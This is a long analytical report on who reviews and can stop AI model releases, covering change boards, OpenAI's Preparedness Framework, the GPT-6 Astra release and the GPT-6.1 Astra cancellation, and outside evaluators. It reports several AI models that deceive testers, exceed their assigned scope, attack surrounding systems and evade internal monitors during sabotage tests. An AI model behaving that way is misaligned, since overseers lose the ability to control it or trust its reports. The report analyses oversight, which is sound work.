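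Firms shorten some of the usual checks to make emergency changes quickly. About 1.5 per cent of these changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the average for all changes. This does not show that the usual checks add little, because many emergency changes repair a fault that staff have already recorded, and staff may not open a second record if the repair goes wrong. Staff may also be more careful in an emergency.

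Some of the FCA's results support keeping established procedures. Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, an approach that joins development and operations and often releases software quickly, had a slightly higher failure rate, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. "Governance arrangements" covers much more than boards, and a firm may change its arrangements because it has just had a bad year. Even so, these results are a reason not to conclude that removing formal oversight by itself makes a company safer.

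### Why waiting might cause failures

DORA argues that outside approval has a poor record because it slows delivery, so teams release larger batches less often, and larger batches are more likely to fail. DORA reports that its data support this explanation.

Suppose the retailer's developers finish one change every working day, and each change has a 2 per cent chance of causing a fault. If they release each one when it is ready, 2 per cent of releases fail. If a board meets once a month, about 20 changes go live together. Provided that faults occur independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 is faulty is:

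1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

A third of releases now fail, although developers still cause an average of 0.4 faults for every 20 changes, the same rate as before. If a company counts each release as one change, its failure rate will rise with batch size even if its customers suffer no more harm. Part of the relationship between batch size and failure could therefore come from how changes are counted.

Large batches can also do damage. When the shop breaks just after a single change, engineers know where to look first. After 20 changes, there are 20 possible causes, plus 190 pairs of changes that might have clashed, and undoing the whole release also removes the changes that worked. Fixes are delayed too, and one for the leaking chatbot would wait about two weeks on average for a monthly meeting.

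The FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better on a measure that accounted for the severity and duration of incidents, so counting alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But these firms also tended to have newer technology and more automation. Old systems are hard to change in small steps and also fail more often, which could produce the same pattern even if release size had no effect. To separate the effects of release size and technology, a study would have to vary release size within firms that have similar technology.

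### From software changes to model releases

The firms in the FCA's study made an average of 35,000 changes each in 2019, or almost 100 a day. At that rate, even a short delay creates a queue. An AI developer that releases a few major models a year has no comparable queue, and a month's review adds relatively little to a project that has already taken many months.

The developer also cannot easily make the batch smaller. Training produces a single set of weights, so the batch is already large when the board first sees it, and the developer cannot release a new model's abilities a few at a time. The developer can limit how many people use the model at first, which reduces the harm from a fault but still exposes those users to the whole model.

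The batch-size argument applies much better to the frequent changes around a model, such as new prompts, content filters and connections to other software. If a board reviewed these changes only once a month, they would pile up and then go live together. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o illustrates the risk of combining changes, although it does not show that a slow board was responsible.

DORA's preferred method also depends on noticing a fault quickly and undoing it. This works for a payment system, because a failed payment produces an error message and engineers can restore the old version. A harmful answer from a language model may produce no error. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights other people have downloaded or reverse an attack the model has helped someone carry out. When a mistake is that hard to undo, a delay before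 release is more useful than for an ordinary software change.

One of DORA's criticisms, that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, does apply to AI. A board of senior staff reading a summary of a model's tests may be further from the work than a bank's change board is. The board needs members who can question the testers and ask for another test, or it will add a delay without adding much knowledge.

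DORA would still keep boards to coordinate teams and to weigh in on important decisions that trade off speed against business risk. Releasing a highly capable model is such a decision. DORA and the FCA therefore give a reason not to send every prompt edit to a board, but little reason to release a new frontier model without board review.

### Who decides what is high-risk

Reserving the board for high-risk releases also gives its members time to examine each one. A board with 200 hours a year for reviews can spend 12 minutes on each of 1,000 changes, or 20 hours on each of ten. In 20 hours the retailer's board could try to break into the chatbot, but in 12 minutes it could do little more than ask whether anyone had tested it.

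The objection is that someone must first pick out the right ten. The board can catch a flaw only in a release that reaches it, so its overall record is a product:

share of serious flaws caught = share that reach the board × share of those that the board catches

| Serious flaws that reach the board | Of those, caught by the board | Serious flaws caught overall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 42% |
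| 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 63% |

A board that catches every serious flaw it sees, but sees only 60 per cent of them, catches slightly fewer than an ordinary board that sees 90 per cent. A company that is poor at choosing which deployments go to its board may therefore gain more by improving that selection than by recruiting more distinguished members.

Sorting goes wrong partly because the people who know a change best usually want to release it. Labels can also mean different things at different firms. Emergency changes made up 3 to 5 per cent of all changes in the FCA's study, but almost 20 per cent at some firms. Old technology seems to explain part of this difference, but a firm with an unusually high share would still be sensible to check whether staff were using the label to get changes through review faster.

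Honest staff can misjudge risks too. The retailer's fraud detector failed because an engineer rewrote a slow calculation to make it faster. Almost any sorting rule based on the engineer's description would have classed the change as routine, so the board would never have heard of it.

The two finance boards in Hadley and colleagues' interviews partly avoid this problem by reviewing every model and varying only the depth of the review. The board's own experts decide how much review each model needs, but they have to look at least briefly at all of them. DORA suggests continuous analysis that flags high-risk changes early. A company could base this analysis partly on facts that developers can't easily downplay, such as whether a change gives a model new permissions or how many departments have edited the component.

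A board can also test the sorting by examining a random sample of the changes that others have labelled low-risk. The sample has to be fairly large. If the board checks 30 of these changes and finds no labelling mistakes, almost 10 per cent of all the changes labelled low-risk could still be mislabelled, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the board would have to check about 300 and find no mistakes.

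## Who can stop a release at the leading AI developers

A review board can stop a dangerous release only if it has the power to or can persuade someone who does. The largest AI developers publish procedures for their most capable models, and these name at least some of the people with that power. It is harder to find out how the procedures work under pressure. The best evidence is a pair of decisions from September 2026, when OpenAI released one model that it considered dangerous and, 25 days later, confirmed that it had shelved another.

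### Recommending, deciding, delaying and reversing

Suppose the retailer's security engineer finds the leak in the chatbot a week before launch. If the engineer can only make recommendations, the head of customer service may read the engineer's report and launch anyway. An engineer with the power to delay can hold up the launch until somebody repairs the chatbot. The head of customer service decides whether to launch and can accept any remaining risk. The retailer's directors can reverse that decision if they hear about it.

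The power to stop a release is more useful before launch than after. Directors who learn two weeks after launch that a chatbot is leaking addresses can shut it down, but they can't recover the addresses that strangers have already copied. They can do much more if managers have to tell them about a risky launch beforehand. A reviewer's request for another test delays the launch only if the person deciding has to wait for the result.

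### A high-risk release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability opens a route with no precedent. Harm counts as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's Frontier Governance Framework uses a much lower bar of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

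Under the April 2025 text, a model that may have reached the High threshold for hacking goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. They compile the results in a capabilities report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a deeper investigation, such as attacks by human experts.
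3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a safeguards report. This lists the ways in which the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the residual risk.
4. The group makes one of three findings. It can recommend release because it is confident in the safeguards, ask for more evidence that they work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
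5. The chief executive, or someone whom the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

Even the most negative of the group's three findings comes with suggestions for how the release could go ahead. The group aims to disrupt the company's plans as little as the risk allows.

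The group has final authority to approve the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm and to settle doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. Its chair can make any final decision the group needs, so a split among members need not cause a delay. But the company's leadership appoints the chair and members, and may renew the members' one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive can therefore release a model without waiting for further tests the group has requested.

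The chief executive or a delegate also decides on proposed changes to the framework, after the group reviews them and makes a recommendation. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, although he was happy with the update overall (Fortune, 2025).

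The revised text also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are real restrictions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

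At OpenAI, the board committee is the strongest check on the chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a copy of a report by The Verge. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. However, the Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" without requiring executives to bring a decision to it before launch, so directors have to learn of a problem in time to stop a release.

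The procedure also depends on an early estimate of what a model can do. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. If staff underestimate a model before a release, the group may never receive a safeguards report.

### What the August 2026 rewrite has changed

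In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would update its April 2025 framework to cover training as well as release, and to suit more capable models. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the April 2025 document for details of who decides on releases, and in September the company still used that document's thresholds to explain a launch. The April 2025 division of powers therefore probably still applies, although OpenAI may follow newer, unpublished internal rules.

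The Frontier Governance Framework also requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for the purposes of EU law, but neither duty gives the Safety Advisory Group a veto over releases.

The clearest changes since August give more people the power to stop training. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a model's output in research within 35 seconds of giving the order. In November OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and lists the announcement on its *Safety* page.

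OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms makes pausing the default during training, but a release can go ahead even if the Safety Advisory Group has said nothing. A practical reason for the difference is that pausing a training run for an hour costs far less than cancelling a launch. But a worried employee may therefore find it easier to pause a model's training than to stop its release.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

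METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The companies differ in who decides what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025 let the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, whose job is to make sure the company follows the policy, decide whether to release a model. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, they had to share it and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, so the directors had a chance to object. The board also had to approve changes to the policy. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the current division of powers may be different.

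The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to binding review. Once a model reaches one of the danger thresholds, the company may release it only after an internal governance body has judged the safety case adequate. An earlier version named three company councils that might make that judgment. The framework does not specify which body would decide a particular case, how its members would vote, or whether Google's senior executives could overrule them.

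xAI, which develops the Grok models, has a thinner procedure. METR's comparison describes its policy as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most others. The August 2025 version, for example, required a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Fixed limits have one advantage over a committee, because an executive cannot talk a test score into changing its mind. But someone still has to choose the tests and the limits, and half is a generous allowance for lying. The policy described no standing group to review a release, so employees who noticed a danger that the tests did not measure would have had no obvious place to take it.

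| Developer and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can delay or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards, with outside advice | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | No specific veto; the board and the trust learn of the decision beforehand |
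| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Not specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | No standing group | Not specified, but benchmark limits apply | Not specified |

An empty cell in the last column means that the company's safety policy gives no one the specific job of intervening. The directors can normally still overrule or dismiss the chief executive, whatever the policy says, but someone with that specific job is more likely to ask for the evidence before a launch.

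### Astra, delayed and then released

OpenAI's procedure had its hardest test so far in August 2026, when the company found it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level in any category.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements |
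| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 September | Added to the published limitations of its alignment tests |

There is strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers during training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by human experts, it built an attack that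 could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

The evidence that the safeguards were good enough is more mixed. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did.

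OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to attempt sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to justify the release. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the traps related to the model's training and add that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

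Under the framework, chief executive Sam Altman or a delegate therefore had to weigh the model's better behavior against reduced visibility into its reasoning, and accept the remaining risk. *Path to Astra* and the safety overview present the conclusion as the company's own and do not say who made the decision. Neither mentions what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board committee reviewed the decision.

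It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The April 2025 version of its framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the update only after Astra had come close to that level, and it continued the parts of Astra's development that met its stricter security requirements. OpenAI told reporters that it was slowing down as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That is correct if the new requirements were the safeguards the framework called for, but if they were an interim measure, OpenAI should have stopped all of the work.

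Writing the standard after seeing the model tempts a developer to write one that the model can pass. OpenAI had a reasonable excuse, because it would have been difficult to specify safeguards in 2025 for abilities that no model yet had. Outside readers would still find the decision easier to trust if the company had published the standard before announcing that Astra met it.

The delay disrupted OpenAI's research and left customers with a more restricted model. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest training run for longer. Some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September. The released model's monitors sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI has not put a dollar figure on any of this. Some of the disruption came from the Hugging Face incident,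 which would have forced the company to strengthen its research systems whatever rating Astra received. The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, as a model that could do more complex work with less human help. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

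Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for further directions, Ray reported. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. These faults are especially worrying together, because damage is hard to notice when a model exceeds its instructions and then gives a misleading account of its work.

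Jain explained the decision in public, but she may not have made it, and the published accounts don't describe the procedure the company used. Deception is not one of the three dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks, but the framework treats minimal signs of deception as one possible reason to believe that a highly capable model won't cause severe harm on its own. If GPT-6.1 Astra could hack as well as GPT-6 Astra, its poor results would have weakened the case for its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group may have found the safeguards insufficient. Or the company may have applied an ordinary product standard without involving the group.

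The cancellation is good evidence that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI even when the company has a date in mind. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if stopping would badly hurt its business. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI already had a new model to offer. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that the cancellation set it back by weeks. Cancelling GPT-6 Astra itself, after months of work and with nothing comparable ready to replace it, would have been a harder test of the company's willingness to stop.

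### A single decider or a veto

The main argument against advisory review is that it leaves the final decision to the person with the most reason to release the model. This doesn't require a reckless chief executive. Let *G* be what the developer gains by releasing a model now instead of later, *p* the chance that the release causes a disaster, *H* the cost of the disaster, and *s* the share of that cost that the developer itself would bear. Leaving aside the benefits to customers:

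the release pays for the developer if G > s × p × H

the release pays for society if G > p × H

Suppose the developer would gain $200 million from a release, a disaster would cost $50 billion, and the developer would bear a tenth of that. The release is a bad bet for society if the chance of disaster is above 0.4 per cent, but it is a bad bet for the developer only above 4 per cent. Between those figures, a chief executive pursuing the company's interests would overrule a reviewer pursuing the public's. At 1 per cent, for example, the expected damage is $500 million, but the developer expects to bear only $50 million of it.

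A veto could correct this, but reviewers have incentives of their own. Colleagues may blame a safety officer for an accident and give no credit for a successful release. The officer would then be tempted to block a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, even if the expected damage is $50 million and the gain is $200 million. Blocking a release can also leave people using something worse. Vetoing Astra, for example, would have kept customers on Sol, which was less capable of hacking but, in OpenAI's tests, stayed within limits on its behaviour less reliably.

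Those who favor a single decision-maker also argue that this avoids deadlock and makes responsibility clear. The deadlock argument seems weaker, because the Safety Advisory Group's chair can already settle disagreements within the group, and a company could give the group a binding vote with a deadline, after which any dispute with the chief executive would go to the board. This would work only if the directors received accurate information. If Helen Toner's account of what Altman told OpenAI's directors in 2022 about the joint safety board's approvals is correct, directors have a reason to hear from the group directly.

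Clear responsibility is a better argument for having one person decide. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, naming one AI agent as safety lead worked better than telling every agent that it was responsible. But that agent's special duty was safety, while a chief executive also answers for revenue and keeping up with competitors. The public can also hold a single decision-maker accountable only if it knows who that person is, and OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not name anyone. Employees may know more, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

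Competition raises *G* for every developer, because one that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI has said its pauses in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Days before OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, Anthropic maintained that it had no need to slow down because its safeguards were already strong enough, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, which could push a chief executive either to release or to wait, since investors dislike delays but would dislike a disaster more.

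In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards requiring every developer to show that its safeguards worked before passing an agreed capability threshold. Such standards would reduce *G* in the formula, because competitors would also have to wait. A veto inside one company would leave *G* unchanged, and the reviewer would have to resist it.

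In September, OpenAI's leaders delayed one release and cancelled another, so advisory review does not always give way to the launch schedule. These decisions don't settle the argument, because neither involved a known disagreement. Nobody outside the company knows whether the Safety Advisory Group ever recommended against a release that went ahead. If leadership accepts every recommendation, the public can't tell whether that is because the group's judgement is good or because the group recommends only what leadership already wants.

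Outsiders also learn about only some of the decisions to stop a release. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and developers may have quietly dropped other models for similar reasons, so the number of known cancellations is a minimum. For releases that go ahead, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons and to keep a record of the group's decisions. It could easily include in each announcement what the group recommended and whether the chief executive followed the recommendation.

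## How independent the reviewers are

A safety group that agrees with every release management proposes may be judging well or avoiding conflict. One way to tell is to ask how independent the group is, though it may be independent in some respects and not in others. Its independence depends on who appoints and pays the reviewers, who receives their findings, who decides what they may see, and who decides whether the findings become public.

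Suppose the retailer's head of customer service hires a security firm to test the chatbot. The firm can read all the code, but it reports to the person who wants to launch the chatbot and will decide whether to hire the firm again. A university researcher needs nothing from the retailer and can publish anything, but can only type questions into the public chatbot. An internal auditor can read the code and take the findings straight to the directors, but is paid by the retailer and can't warn its customers.

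### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies use the three lines model to assign responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell a product own its risks. Risk and compliance staff advise them, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors assess the work of both groups and report to the board of directors rather than to the chief executive. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests how an AI developer could use the model.

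| Line | Job | At an AI developer | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Build the product and manage its risks | Research leads, engineers, product managers | The chatbot and fraud-detector teams |
| Second | Advise, monitor and challenge the builders | Risk management, legal and compliance staff | A risk officer outside both teams |
| Third | Assess the other two and report to the board | Internal auditors | An auditor who reports to the directors |

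Safety researchers are hard to place in this table. A team that designs filters to stop a model from helping attackers has built part of the product, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether the filters work. Schuett observes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and advises companies not to assign them oversight. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does some of this oversight, but its members are leaders from across the company, and some may also run teams that build models.

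The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75 per cent said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. A survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany provides some evidence about internal audit on its own. Managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. But this measures what managers believed, and auditors tend to pick the riskiest units, which have the most room to improve.

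Critics of the model point out that companies have often rewarded the builders for profit rather than caution, and that risk staff may lack the skill to challenge them. Risk staff may also not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Dividing the work among three groups can lead each group to rely on the others, just as several approvers can all trust the same test report.

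### The case for internal audit

Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about a company from its executives. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that auditors could give directors a second source. A chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer. If Helen Toner's account is right, an auditor could have told OpenAI's directors in 2022 that the joint safety board had approved only one of the three additions to GPT-4.

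Auditors at an AI developer could ask why the company tests for some dangerous abilities and not others. They could sit in on discussions of test results, where people who want to launch may interpret the results too favourably. They could find out whether staff take the company's safety framework seriously or only complete its formal steps. Schuett adds that auditors could be a contact for worried employees. For example, an engineer who thinks a model is trying to gain power, and whose research lead has threatened dismissal, could tell an auditor who does not report to that lead.

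Schuett admits three limits to audits. First, they take time and annoy people. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the company's methods, which could have added weeks or months. Second, senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Third, the benefits depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

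When Schuett wrote, no leading AI developer appeared to have an internal audit function that covered these risks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favour a chief audit executive on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists. The executive can examine the most sensitive material without letting it leave the company, while the specialists add skills and credibility. Auditors recruited from the company's own safety teams would need a cooling-off period before examining controls they helped design.

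The timing of audits is harder to get right. Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of a developer's tests could be three releases out of date. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, and more frequent audits for model tests. When something unexpected happens, auditors in other fields use rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that it might have critical hacking ability, so even a rapid review would have been too slow.

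Auditors also need interviews, incident records and system logs to learn what staff actually do, because written policies describe only what staff are supposed to do. An auditor who read only Equifax's policies for handling security incidents might have been satisfied, but the credit-reporting company failed to patch known vulnerabilities that attackers then exploited in 2017. Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors who are refused a company's technical records state openly that they can offer only limited assurance. Their advice is based on professional standards and experience in other industries, and they report no trial of it at an AI developer.

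### Effective challenge at a bank

Banks have long had to check the mathematical models they use to make decisions. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance that made "effective challenge" the guiding principle of such checks. They defined it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

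Separating reviewers from a model's developers improves the reviewers' incentives, but it doesn't make them more competent and may reduce their influence. The guidance therefore allowed developers to do some of the checking, provided that somebody independent examined their work critically.

JPMorgan had a separate Model Review Group, but the bank still made a well-known mistake in approving a risk model in 2012. That January, trades by its Chief Investment Office pushed the bank over a limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. Traders in London thought the existing model overstated the risk, and an employee who reported to one of them had been building a replacement. The Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of the month, and the office's reported risk fell by about half. Its portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether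 borrowers will repay, went on to lose about $6 billion that year.

According to the bank's *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), the reviewers approved the new model knowing that it ran on spreadsheets that somebody had to update by copying and pasting. They expected the office to automate it later. They asked for only limited back-testing, which compares a model's predictions with what actually happened, and did not analyse the results closely enough. The task force found some evidence that they had hurried because of pressure from the office, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

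Investigators later found an error in one of the spreadsheets. To measure how much a rate had changed from *a* to *b*, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the two values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

intended: (b − a) / ((a + b) / 2)

actual: (b − a) / (a + b)

The second result is always half the first. A move from 100 to 104 counts as about 2 per cent instead of 3.9 per cent, so the market looks half as volatile as it is. The task force could not establish how far the error lowered the final figure or when it entered the spreadsheet, so the reviewers may never have had a chance to see it, but they did see a process in which such errors were likely.

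JPMorgan's Model Review Group was separate from the traders on the organisation chart, but it still gave way to their deadline. The case is a warning to AI developers, whose reviewers, such as Irregular's testers, also work under time pressure. The account of the pressure on the group comes from JPMorgan's own managers, who had reasons to blame a lower-level group. A better risk model would not by itself have stopped the traders, but with a higher risk figure they would have had to sell or openly ask for a higher limit.

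### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied the story. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

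The two accounts disagree about whether a team still exists but agree that OpenAI has assigned areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams. The effect on independence depends on whether those teams also build models or safeguards. If they do, the people who assess the dangers now work more closely with the people whose work they assess. If the teams do only safety work, little has changed. Constantin has a separate concern that no single team now sees all the risks together, although Jain still could.

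OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the reported break-up, so bad test results could still reach someone with the power to act on them. But the model's worst results were for deception and exceeding its instructions, which are not among the subjects in dispute.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members from METR company equipment, desks and access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators who have expertise, hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. *Six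 évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. The company can, however, require redactions.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

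The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also believed the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

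Anthropic's own staff had already written those examples down. METR's contribution was to tell the public that the full report was less reassuring than the published one. It also made clear that the conclusion of low risk might no longer hold as models improve, even if the safeguards keep working.

METR saw much more for its next assessment but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"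 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A reader can check the reasoning of the October review against a public report, but has to take much of the November assessment on trust, which makes METR's independence more important. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organisations' employees are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

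The most serious objection seems to be that METR has access to Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank examiner has legal authority to stay. Throwing METR out would attract bad publicity, which gives it some protection, but Anthropic could also quietly decline to renew the arrangement. The social ties matter too, though they have not stopped METR from publishing criticism. Experts are scarce enough that excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave few people able to do the reviews.

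Outside reviewers can also help before they have found anything, because preparing evidence for them gives a company's staff a reason to look again. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while gathering records for METR. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

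### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The agreements the company announced in November are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, also have agreements with OpenAI.

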